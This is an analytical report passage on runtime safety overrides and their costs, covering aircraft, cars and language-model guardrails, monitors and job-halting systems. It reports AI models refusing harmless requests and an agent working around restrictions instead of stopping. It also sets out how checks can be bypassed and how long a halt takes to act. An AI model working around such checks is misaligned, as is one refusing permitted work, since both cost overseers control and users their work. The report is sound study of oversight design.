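The collision-avoidance system Auto GCAS had three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. Pilots can switch it off, and in one study a pilot said they would probably do so after a single false activation.

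*Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of ground collision technology at the time. Pilots soon learned to ignore the warnings, and a pilot who had fainted could not respond to them.

To find out what counts as a nuisance, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up at their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated the timing and their anxiety. The researchers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) calls this interval the nuisance budget.

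In the 45-degree dive above, the aircraft descends about 720 feet in 1.5 seconds, so the system should start the pull-up between roughly 1,720 and 1,000 feet above the ground. In the 10-degree dive, the range is about 230 to 54 feet. A real aircraft also needs height for the initial delay and any roll. The same 1.5 seconds must cover all errors in navigation, the terrain map and the autopilot. If the combined errors exceed that, the designers must accept a system that either activates unnecessarily at times or fails to prevent some collisions.

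Pilots can adjust this trade-off. The normal mode has adequate safety buffers for most flying, while a second mode reduces them for low-level flight and gives less protection. The system also does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. These exclusions reduce protection, but they prevent the override from causing a crash. For example, a navigation fault might otherwise make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

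Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Other reasons were its reliability, its familiar recovery manoeuvre and two arrows on the display that move together as an intervention approaches. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could misuse those arrows to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would. The system's designers assumed that pilots would fly as they did before they had it.

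### Saves, tests and missing rates

AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, credited Auto GCAS with saving 10 F-16s and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's undated page *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* lists 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The totals probably differ because they cover different periods and aircraft types.

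In 2020, the system saved two pilots who had fainted over a Nevada training range. Popular Science reported that it engaged at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery.

By 2009, according to Skoog, an experimental F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries with over 40 pilots. Testers then began flights with at least four seconds to spare and reduced the margin in stages to 1.5 seconds. The Air Force's Air Combat Command reports 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in testing that ended in 2010.

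If those 1,670 recoveries were independent and typical of service, the true failure rate would be below about 0.18% with 95% confidence. That rate covers only recoveries the system has begun and excludes dangers it fails to recognize, which helps explain how a system with no failures in these tests could have a design goal of preventing up to 98% of historical accidents.

None of these accounts gives the number of unnecessary recoveries in service or the flying hours over which the saves occurred, so the F-16's intervention and nuisance rates cannot be calculated from them. The accounts show large benefits and continued use, but not how much the overrides reduce performance.

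The U.S. military is still extending the system. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes upgrades to the F-16 version, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports plans to install it on two types of naval aircraft.

### Two activations an hour in light aircraft

Nuisance rates are available for a civilian version. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) replayed recorded flights of Cessna 172s, a common training aircraft, through NASA's ground-avoidance software. They counted how often the software, which never controlled these aircraft, would have taken over.

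From January to April 2021, the system would have activated 6,757 times in 3,377 flight hours, or about twice an hour. About 34% of the 8,241 flight segments would have had at least one activation. Most activations would have occurred near runways, especially when student pilots practised landing and taking off again without stopping.

The software already suppressed activations inside rectangles drawn around known runways. In a test on the March flights, this cut activations from 3,482 to 1,819 and raised the share of flights without any from 40% to 66%. Many of the rest came just outside the rectangles. Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing activations within a set distance of a runway instead, although a larger zone would leave more of the approach unprotected.

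The replay has several weaknesses. The recordings contained position errors and at best one reading a second, so the researchers had to estimate the aircraft's bank angle. They also ignored wind. Some activations were justified, such as those during practice emergency landings away from runways. A real intervention would have changed the rest of the flight, but in the replay the same pilot could trigger the software again on every circuit.

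A rough calculation shows how demanding the nuisance requirement is. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) gives a US rate of 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours of general aviation, which is mostly private and training flights. Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that ground avoidance could prevent up to 26.2% of fatal accidents. At most, that is one accident prevented in about 390,000 hours, during which the software would activate about 780,000 times at the replayed rate of about two activations per hour.

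If one activation in 780,000 caused a fatal accident that would not otherwise have happened, the system would cause as many fatal accidents as it prevented. Most activations would occur close to the ground during landing or take-off, when an unexpected manoeuvre is particularly dangerous. "Do no harm" therefore has to come first even if the only aim is to save lives.

In simulation, the same software prevented a collision in 98.5% of more than 60,000 conditions. Protection and nuisance are measured separately, and a system can do very well on one and badly on the other.

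An experimental version did better in real flights. LeClair and colleagues report that it caused little nuisance over 53 flights and 61.3 hours, including low-level flying and operations around airports. The replayed rate of two activations an hour would have produced about 123 in that time. Both the software version and the type of flying differed, so the comparison does not show which change helped, but it suggests that protection is possible with fewer than two activations an hour.

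### What an override of human pilots can show

The F-16's override, like others, would work the same way if a neural network were flying. In that respect, its saves are also evidence that an override can work with a learned controller.

The intervention rate is much harder to transfer to learned controllers. Pilots know they must not hit the ground and usually turn away well before the override would act. A network trained only to complete a task quickly may fly along the boundary and trigger the override continually. The docking experiments described earlier showed how much the intervention rate depends on training.

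The acceptable margin may also differ. The 1.5-second limit is based on what pilots found comfortable, which doesn't apply to a neural network. An override on an uncrewed aircraft could therefore intervene earlier, but it would still reduce performance if the mission required low flying. Engineers would have to measure that loss directly rather than rely on pilot feedback.

Human pilots can also interrupt the recovery or switch the system off, which protects them from a faulty override. Giving a learned controller the same power would defeat the purpose of the override, so an uncrewed aircraft needs another way to handle a false activation, such as a remote operator or a second independent check.

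### Steering along a runway with a neural network

Taxiing is a simpler task, and a learned component already does part of it. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking* (He and Schumann) reports flight-simulator tests of a NASA system. A neural network estimated the aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line and the direction it was pointing, using images from a camera on the wing. A simple conventional controller then used those estimates to steer.

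Because the learned component estimates a position instead of issuing commands, the override has to detect bad estimates. The design by He and Schumann uses a runtime monitor that checks measurements such as image quality, and how they change over time. If the current network is unsuitable, the monitor first looks for another network that works in those conditions. If it finds none, it switches to a verified fallback.

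Of the two networks in the study, the first performed better overall but failed when a patch of dirt was at certain places on the camera lens. The second was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. Switching between them would let the aircraft continue in some cases where a conventional Simplex system would have to use the fallback.

Switching to a second network could reduce the performance loss, but it makes the monitor more important because the second network is also unverified. The monitor has to establish that this network is safe in the present conditions. Both networks use the same camera, so a completely blocked lens would disable both. The monitor also needs protection against chattering, or rapid switching back and forth. One example rule allows a switch only if image quality has been poor for 10 seconds and the new network has not been active in the previous 20 seconds. Such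 a delay is reasonable for choosing the better of two safe networks but would be too long if the aircraft were about to leave the runway.

Both networks had noticeable errors when tested alone, but the complete system performed satisfactorily with either because the steering controller tolerated the errors. An override that reacted to every inaccurate estimate would therefore intervene more often than necessary. He and Schumann do not report how often the monitor switched to the fallback or how much this slowed taxiing, so the study demonstrates the design without measuring its effect on performance.

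### Learned agents in the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight controllers. Between December 2022 and September 2023, learned controllers flew it on 21 test flights in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The later flights included mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other.

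Safety pilots on board could disconnect the learned controller at any time. The aircraft also has automatic limits that return control to the pilots if an experimental controller exceeds the permitted range. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the pilots had not needed to use their safety switch during the dogfights. It did not say how often the automatic limits disconnected the controller or publish the results of the fights, so the effect of the safety limits on combat performance is unknown.

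The engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. This is close to the original purpose of Simplex. But part of the protection came from trained pilots watching a short series of flights, and an uncrewed aircraft would lack that protection.

### Spacecraft still rely on simulation and laboratory tests

The Air Force Research Laboratory's STARS programme developed a neural network to control satellites that inspect other spacecraft. Hobbs and colleagues reported in 2025 that an override checks the network's commands against 14 limits on motion, power, temperature and the satellite's position relative to other objects. Human operators choose which trained network to use, set some of the limits and can send scripted commands that replace the network's own.

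The mission was hypothetical, and the programme tested the controllers in simulation. Its laboratory uses flying drones to reproduce the movement of several satellites. There is therefore no intervention rate from orbit, and the best figures for the effect on task performance are still the simulated docking and inspection results above.

One STARS experiment shows why checking only the thrusters may not be enough. A learned planner chose points for three satellites to visit, and a lower-level controller moved them between those points. When two points were less than 250 metres apart and another satellite was likely to cross the route, a collision was practically certain. Training the lower-level controller to avoid collisions did little good when it received such a plan.

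An override on the thrusters might still stop the satellite, but it would repeatedly block the planned route. A check on the planner could reject the route before the satellite set off. In their 2022 paper, Hobbs and colleagues describe nested designs of this kind, with separate checks on the mission plan, the route, the guidance commands and the basic stability of the vehicle. An early check can prevent a series of later interventions, but each added layer needs its own verification and may add conservatism.

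Earlier autonomous spacecraft used different technology. NASA's Deep Space One, launched in 1998, operated without human supervision for a total of 24 hours. In 2005, the DART spacecraft, which followed a pre-programmed approach, hit the satellite it was supposed to meet after a series of faults. Neither mission measured how much an override reduces a learned controller's performance.

### What aviation standards ask for

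ASTM F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, describes an override of the Simplex type. According to He and Schumann, it treats the learned component's output as untrusted even when all inputs are reliable. A separately certified monitor, made of conventional software, must always be able to indicate whether the output is safe to use. The fallback may offer only restricted operation.

The standard allows several fallbacks, such as separate ones for terrain, other aircraft and no-fly zones. These can conflict, since climbing away from a hill could put the aircraft in another's path. Hobbs and colleagues describe the best way to combine fallbacks as an open research question. One approach is to integrate them into a single system that looks for a manoeuvre avoiding all the dangers at once. The Air Force has flight-tested a combined system for ground and mid-air collisions, which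 AFRL regarded as ready for use except that it still needed a suitable data link between aircraft.

A learned component must still be examined even if it has an override. He and Schumann summarize guidance that EASA, the European aviation regulator, published in 2021 for machine-learning systems that assist people. The guidance sets objectives for the intended use, safety assessment, data, learning process and risk mitigation, and full certification requires meeting all of them. An override helps mainly with risk mitigation. EASA extended the guidance in 2024 to systems that work more closely with people.

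In the United States, the FAA accepts some industry standards as ways to comply with its performance-based rules for small aircraft. In an FAA-sponsored report that is not FAA policy, LeClair and colleagues propose how a ground-avoidance system could meet those rules. The autopilot and the avoidance system would have to be functionally independent, the terrain database would need controlled updates, and regulators would have to limit both unsafe behaviour and nuisance activations.

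The proposal takes its approach to residual risk from airliner collision-avoidance systems. These can occasionally cause a collision, so regulators compare the risk with the system to the risk without it. This is the comparison made above for the Cessnas. It makes the nuisance rate part of the safety case as well as a matter of comfort, so an applicant would need evidence from both ordinary flights and simulated emergencies.

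### When a whole fleet stops

An F-16's fallback has to keep the aircraft flying, but a driverless car's fallback can stop the car, which is usually safer than driving on when its software can't determine what to do. The Perception Simplex tests described earlier showed the drawbacks such a stop can have for one car. When many cars share the same streets, the drawbacks also depend on how many stop at once.

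On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo driverless taxis stopped in streets and at junctions, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained three days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation before proceeding.

The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the power cut caused a surge of requests for confirmation, and some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation procedure as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It planned to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross such junctions with less delay.

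Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose a fleet's remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, 10 requests arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises this to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait seven and a half minutes.

Testing one car at a time would miss this problem, because each car would get an immediate answer. The cost formula at the start of this report doesn't account for it either, since it gives every switch to the fallback a fixed cost c, but here c rises with the number of other cars that have stopped. The stopped cars also delay people outside the fleet, including bus passengers and ambulance crews stuck behind them.

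A power cut, a lost network connection or a faulty software update can stop hundreds of cars at once because it affects them all, whereas independent faults rarely would. Operators therefore need to test the fallback with the whole fleet requesting help at once, and either provide enough remote staff for that case or use a fallback that does not need them. Pulling over to the kerb would block less traffic than stopping in the lane, but the car would need working perception to find a safe place and reach it.

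## Runtime checks on language models and their measured costs

Many language models now work as agents that run code, call software tools or direct robots to complete a task. The model takes the place of the learned controller, and the check acts as the switching rule. Developers have more choice about what happens when a check raises an alarm than they do with a driverless car, because a language model can usually wait without obstructing anyone, while a car that waits for a remote worker can block a street.

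A simple braking program can serve as the fallback for a neural network driving a car, but no simple program can take over from a language model that is writing a report or repairing a database. Most fallbacks for language models therefore stop the task or hand it to someone else.

| Type of check | Switching rule | Fallback | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on an agent's actions | Written conditions, tested at set points such as before an action | Stop, ask the user, take a preset action or make the model reconsider | Nothing about whether the conditions cover every danger |
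| Logic check on a robot's plan | Comparison of the plan with formal constraints | A plan that meets the constraints | The final plan meets the constraints, which may themselves be wrong |
| Classifier on requests and answers | A score above a threshold | Refusal | Nothing |
| Rerouting | A score above a threshold | A less capable model | Nothing |

### Rules on an agent's actions

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small programming language for such rules. Each rule has an event, a condition and a response. For example, before an agent transfers money, a rule can check whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm.

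In one test, an agent controlling a robot arm completed none of the hazardous tasks when hand-written rules were on. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.62% to 54.26%, a relative drop of about 7%.

Rules that permit only listed items may explain some of that loss. One rule lets the robot pour water only onto objects that the rule's author listed as safe to wet, such as houseplants, so it would also stop the robot from watering a harmless object that the author left out.

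In a second test, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about 17% of the alarms were false. A single category accounted for 24 of these false alarms.

That 17% is a share of alarms, not of harmless actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a check catches 9 of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. About 20 of its 29 alarms, or 69%, are false, even though it lets 98% of harmless actions through. The coding test used only risky instructions, so it can't measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

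Wang and colleagues report that the check adds milliseconds of running time, which is negligible next to the seconds a language model may need to choose an action. Responding to an alarm can take much longer, because making the model reconsider requires another model call and asking the user means waiting for a reply.

Writing the rules also takes work. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote them for the robot, 95.56% of the alarms were correct, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards.

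The fallback was more useful when the agent was driving a simulated car. If a vehicle was less than 10 metres ahead, one rule changed the required following and overtaking distances, so the car could continue its journey, much as it would under a safety filter.

### Asking other models to judge an action

Written conditions miss some dangers that depend on context. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a folder called "active" to free disk space. The folder holds a company's only working backups, but the command is valid and the agent has permission to run it.

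One system sends each proposed change to a panel of language models with different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. A separate program makes the change only if enough of them approve. That program can check the votes and signatures mechanically, but nothing proves that the models judged the change correctly.

In tests on 500 scenarios, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single model. The panel added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk. An agent making 100 changes in sequence would wait roughly two and a half to seven minutes in total. That delay might go unnoticed in an overnight maintenance job, but it could matter during an outage.

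The safety results exclude ambiguous scenarios, where a panel is probably most likely to make mistakes. The delays are medians, so they give no upper limit on how long an urgent repair might wait.

### Logic checks on robot plans

Engineers can write some safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "never enter the storeroom". *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) applied this to robots driven by language models. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, developed a version called RoboGuard that writes the detailed constraints itself:

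1. Before deployment, an engineer supplies general rules, such as not harming people, and a list of the robot's commands.
2. While the robot is running, a second language model applies those rules to the robot's current map. If the map shows a person in one area, it might write a constraint against driving there. This model never receives the user's request.
3. A program converts the constraints into a state machine and runs the proposed plan through it.
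4. If the plan meets the constraints, the robot carries it out. If not, the program substitutes a plan that does.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the last two steps always produce a plan that meets the constraints. The proof doesn't cover the second step, where a language model may omit a constraint or write a wrong one. In one simulated test, 4.3% of harmful requests still succeeded, rising to 12.8% when the second model wrote its constraints without first reasoning step by step. The computing overhead of the protection therefore includes that reasoning.

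The robot completed every safe task with and without RoboGuard, both in simulation and in physical tests. This is only weak evidence that the check does not reduce the robot's performance, because the physical tests covered just ten safe behaviours. Even if those were typical of the robot's work, ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The tasks, such as finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, may also have been unlikely to trigger the check.

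Each check used one model query and about 4,330 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The researchers did not convert this into seconds, so it can't be compared with a deadline like the delivery robot's 50 milliseconds. A plan check can be slower than a check on motor commands because a robot needs new plans much less often. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping language models out of direct control and running a conventional Simplex override underneath them. A fast override would still protect the robot if the plan check missed something.

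### Classifiers that block answers

Chatbot developers train classifiers to estimate how likely a conversation is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service refuses the request or stops the answer partway. A refusal prevents the harmful answer but leaves the user's task undone.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which was trained on examples based on written lists of forbidden and permitted topics. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

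Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four later designs. The table gives computing costs relative to the first.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
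| Probe first, larger classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Running the large classifier only when a smaller one finds something suspicious saves compute. In the third design, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one and sends it about 10% of traffic. The total is 0.33 + 0.10, or about 43% of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything.

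The fourth design replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the language model already computes while generating text. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so total compute falls to about 5.5%, an eighth of the previous figure. Anthropic puts the final overhead at roughly 1% of the protected model's compute.

The design with the lowest overhead refused slightly more queries than the third design, at 50 per 100,000 instead of 36. This comparison is rough because the designs did not all protect the same model. Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87% from the original system's rate of 0.38%, but the fall is about a third when measured from the first row of the table.

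The 0.05% comes from a one-month trial in which the classifier scored real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. As in the replayed Cessna flights, users could not react to an intervention, for instance by rephrasing a blocked question and triggering the classifier again. The figure also includes any flagged queries that were harmful, so wrongly flagged queries made up at most 0.05% of the traffic.

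A single alarm ends an answer, so Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over a run of tokens to keep one odd word from triggering an alarm. The waiting rule on NASA's taxiing system has a similar purpose. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a related design for Google's models, in which the probe has two thresholds. Only text that scores between them goes to a language model that uses more compute, so developers can adjust the total compute by moving the thresholds.

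### Who gets the false blocks

A service can have a low false-block rate overall but a high one for a small group of users. Suppose biologists send 0.1% of all queries and receive half of the false blocks. If the overall rate is 0.05%, the service wrongly blocks a quarter of the biologists' queries.

There is some evidence of this kind of concentration. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how often language models themselves refused to screen biological sequences for hazards, so its refusal rates don't measure the classifiers above.

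| Model | Refused harmless sequences | Refused toxin sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.6% | 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6% | 76.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Opus 4.8 refused harmless sequences less than a fifth as often as Sonnet 5, while its refusal rate for toxins was only about six percentage points lower. Refusing most toxins therefore did not require a high rate of false refusals. Developers can also reduce false blocks by retraining a classifier on harmless topics it tends to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this worked in early experiments.

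### Passing a request to a weaker model

A service can send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly available classifier, lists routing as an option alongside allowing, blocking and reviewing a request. Routing is the chatbot response closest to Simplex, because the fallback model continues the task. But nobody has verified the weaker model, so it is safer only to the extent that it can do less harm if it complies with a bad request.

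Published measurements of the performance lost by rerouting flagged requests to a weaker model are scarce, but a hypothetical example shows how rerouting compares with refusing. Suppose a service wrongly flags 50 harmless requests out of 100,000. The main model would have completed 90% of them, and the weaker model completes 70%. Refusing all 50 loses 45 completed requests, while rerouting them loses 10. For the same loss, a service that reroutes could flag 4.5 times as many harmless requests, which would let it use a more cautious threshold.

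The performance loss also depends on how soon the service switches back to the main model. Rerouting a single question has little effect, but a false alarm on the tenth step of a 100-step task can spoil the whole task if the weaker model handles the remaining 90 steps. Physical systems have the same problem when the fallback controller stays active for too long.

### How false blocks add up over a long task

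An agent may take hundreds of actions on one task, and a check can err on each of them. If the check wrongly blocks a share p of harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance that the agent completes n harmless actions without interruption is (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a false-block rate of 5%, only 0.6% of 100-action tasks run without interruption. At a rate of 0.1%, 90% do, and at about 0.01%, 99% do.

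In Wang and colleagues' tests, the robot failed to complete 7.4% of the safe tasks that it would have completed without the runtime check. If each task had five steps, as in one of their examples, and wrongly blocked actions caused all the failures, the false-block rate would be about 1.5% per step. At that rate, only 21% of 100-step tasks would run without a false block, so a check that disrupts few short tasks could make long ones impractical.

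The effect of an interruption depends on what follows it. If every block ends the task, blocking 5% of actions makes the agent almost useless for tasks of 100 actions. If each block only means a two-minute wait for a person's approval, such a task has five interruptions on average and takes ten minutes longer. But He and Yu warn that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve them carelessly, much as pilots learned to ignore early ground-collision warnings.

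Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A faulty rule may block the same harmless command every time, stopping every task that needs the command and no others. More tasks then run uninterrupted than the formula predicts, but retrying the blocked ones doesn't help.

### The cost and speed of stopping a job

Some developers also monitor models during training and internal use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning.

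OpenAI estimates that its new safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. On a fixed number of chips, a 20% overhead leaves room for about 83% of the original work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't charge customers for the monitoring and has not disclosed how much of its total computing it monitors, so the overall cost is unknown.

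If monitoring leads to a decision to intervene, a central system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* stops the research job's model output within 35 seconds. The system is part of the layered approach in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which also includes isolated test environments and safeguards that block outputs.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's Control Room system refuses a halted job's next request for model output. This refusal is delayed because the authorization step briefly stores earlier permissions. In 35 seconds, an agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more actions, and a car travelling at 20 m/s would cover 700 metres.

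The halt itself may be a small part of the total delay. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If both steps take the full time, the 35-second halt makes up about 1% of a delay of just over an hour. 凤凰网 reports that the monitor can also pause a job directly, which would avoid the wait for staff.

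A halt of this kind limits the damage after a model has started to misbehave, whereas a switching rule is meant to prevent the first dangerous action. A delay measured in seconds therefore has a different meaning in each case.

If Control Room fails, it rejects all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. This is a reasonable fallback for research computing, where stopping is usually safe, but one fault could stop every covered job at once. The resulting delay would resemble that of the Waymo power cut, except that it would mainly affect OpenAI's own research.

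### Which figures are comparable with physical control

Task success with and without a check is the most comparable measure. Wang and colleagues' rules lowered the robot's success on safe tasks by 4.4 points. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking tests, adding an override after training changed success by less than three points in seven of eight cases. Both comparisons add a check to a finished controller, but the tasks differ too much to show which kind of check is better.

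Computing overhead is partly comparable across these systems. The 1% for Anthropic's classifiers and the 20% for OpenAI's monitoring are shares of a model's compute, while Feng and colleagues' adaptive shield took 2.5% to 14.3% of training time. These percentages don't show whether a check meets a deadline, and most published delays for language models are averages, medians or targets rather than worst cases.

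A classifier that blocks 0.05% of queries is not necessarily less conservative than a filter that changes 17% of commands, because refusal rates and intervention rates are not comparable. An intervention rate counts control steps, which occur at fixed intervals, while a refusal rate counts queries, which range from one-line questions to the start of an hour's work. Most chatbot users also never come near a forbidden topic, whereas a docking spacecraft has to approach its speed limit to complete the mission.

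False alarms are also judged differently for language models. A calculation can show whether the car approaching a wall could have braked later, but whether a chatbot should have answered a chemistry question depends on a policy and on someone's judgement, so two companies could count the same refusal differently. The safety figures differ too, since the 0.3% of unsafe approvals in He and Yu's tests is a measured rate and not a guarantee.

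The comparison is closest when the task is physical. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's engineering system that follows the Simplex pattern. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine tests them against hard limits, and a validated physics program or collision-avoidance algorithm makes the final decision. In simulations of airflow around aircraft, the researchers credit the rules with a 13-point improvement in capturing the thin layer of air next to the surface. But the system uses language models only to translate people's instructions and help them review evidence, and leaves consequential decisions to programs that engineers can validate.

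## Which conditions for a cheap override hold for general AI

GURU can follow the Simplex pattern because a program can test its actions against physical limits. Much of the work that people give to language models has no such limits. Six conditions kept overrides cheap in the physical systems described so far:

- *A measurable state*: sensors showed how far the car was from the wall and how fast it was moving.
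- *A trusted model*: engineers could predict what each action would lead to and how wrong the prediction might be.
- *A written definition of harm*: nobody disputes whether a car has hit a wall.
- *A safe fallback*: it could keep the machine safe from every state in which the learned controller was allowed to act.
- *Rare need*: the SOTER drone's fallbacks took over about once an hour on patrol.
- *No other route*: every command to the motors passed through the override.

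One condition, that the override is rarely needed, keeps the performance loss small. The other five support the safety guarantee, and when one of them fails, engineers either lose the guarantee or have to widen the margins to keep it. For example, the delivery robot's model left out wheel slip and delayed response, so its override had to predict 0.75 seconds ahead instead of 0.05.

The table applies the conditions to a robot that follows a language model's plans, a software agent that runs commands and uses online services, and a chatbot that gives advice.

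| Condition | Robot | Software agent | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable state | Yes for position and speed, less so for what objects are | Yes for files, no for what people need them for | No |
| Trusted model | Yes for the robot's own motion | Yes in an isolated copy, no for outside services | No |
| Written definition of harm | For collisions and forbidden areas | For specific rules, such as keeping a backup | For listed topics |
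| Safe fallback | Usually, by stopping | Yes, if the computer can undo the action | Not always, since a refusal can do harm |
| Rare need | Depends on how crowded the site is | Depends on the task | Yes for most users |
| No other route | Yes, if the override controls every motor | Hard to ensure | Yes for the answer itself |

### A robot run by a language model

The robot comes closest to meeting all six conditions. A conventional override can measure the robot's position, predict its motion and stop it before a collision, whatever plan the language model produces.

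The conditions hold less well when the danger depends on what an object is. A camera may not show whether a bottle contains water or bleach. Zheng and colleagues warn that sensor errors carry over into the map of objects that the planner uses. They want perception software to report an object as unknown when its identification is uncertain, rather than pass on a guess as fact. The override can then treat unknown objects as dangerous, but this makes the robot much less useful around many unknown objects, such as unlabelled bottles in a cupboard.

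People are also hard to predict. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the robot to be safe for each of them. If a person might walk in any direction at 1.5 metres per second and the robot takes a second to stop, the robot has to start braking 1.5 metres earlier than it would for a wall. That barely slows the robot in an empty warehouse, but in a busy kitchen it might hardly move.

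Stopping can also be unsafe. A robot lifting a patient or carrying a pan of hot oil needs a fallback that finishes the movement.

### A software agent with tools

A program can read a computer's files and permissions exactly, which no robot can do with its surroundings, but it can't tell from them what people rely on the files for. In He and Yu's example of an agent that deletes a company's only working backups, the danger came from how people relied on those files.

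An override can predict the effect of a command by first running it in an isolated copy of the system. This doesn't work for outside services, because nobody can copy a bank or a customer's inbox. Some guardrails use a learned model to predict the consequences instead. According to *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), this does not reliably protect an agent.

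An AI agent working on a computer can have a better fallback than a car. If the computer saves a snapshot before each change, it can undo a bad change completely. An override could use a version of the recoverable set, allowing every change that a tested snapshot can reverse and holding everything else for approval. The agent could edit files freely but would have to wait before making a payment or sending an email.

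The hardest condition to meet is that the agent has no other route. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that a bypass sets a minimum risk equal to the share of actions that avoid the check multiplied by the share of those that are unsafe. If 1% of an agent's actions avoid the check and 5% of those do harm, one action in 2,000 does unchecked harm. Over 1,000 independent actions, the chance of at least one such action is 39%, however good the check is.

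Their theory also assumes a single gate between the learned system and the world. An agent with a command line, a browser and an email account needs several gates, and Wan and colleagues note that their risk calculation would have to be redone for that case.

### A model that gives advice

A chatbot receives a person's words but cannot observe their health, circumstances or intentions, or predict what they will do with the answer. In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson notes that a reader might post an answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. A developer trying to predict whether the answer would misinform anyone would not know whose mind to model.

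Dalrymple and colleagues use harmful advice as an example of a requirement that is hard to write down. Whether advice does harm depends on so many facts that a formal definition would need a very detailed model of the world. Developers could instead require that the AI never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. In practice, developers use substitutes for a formal definition, such as the written lists of topics behind Anthropic's classifiers.

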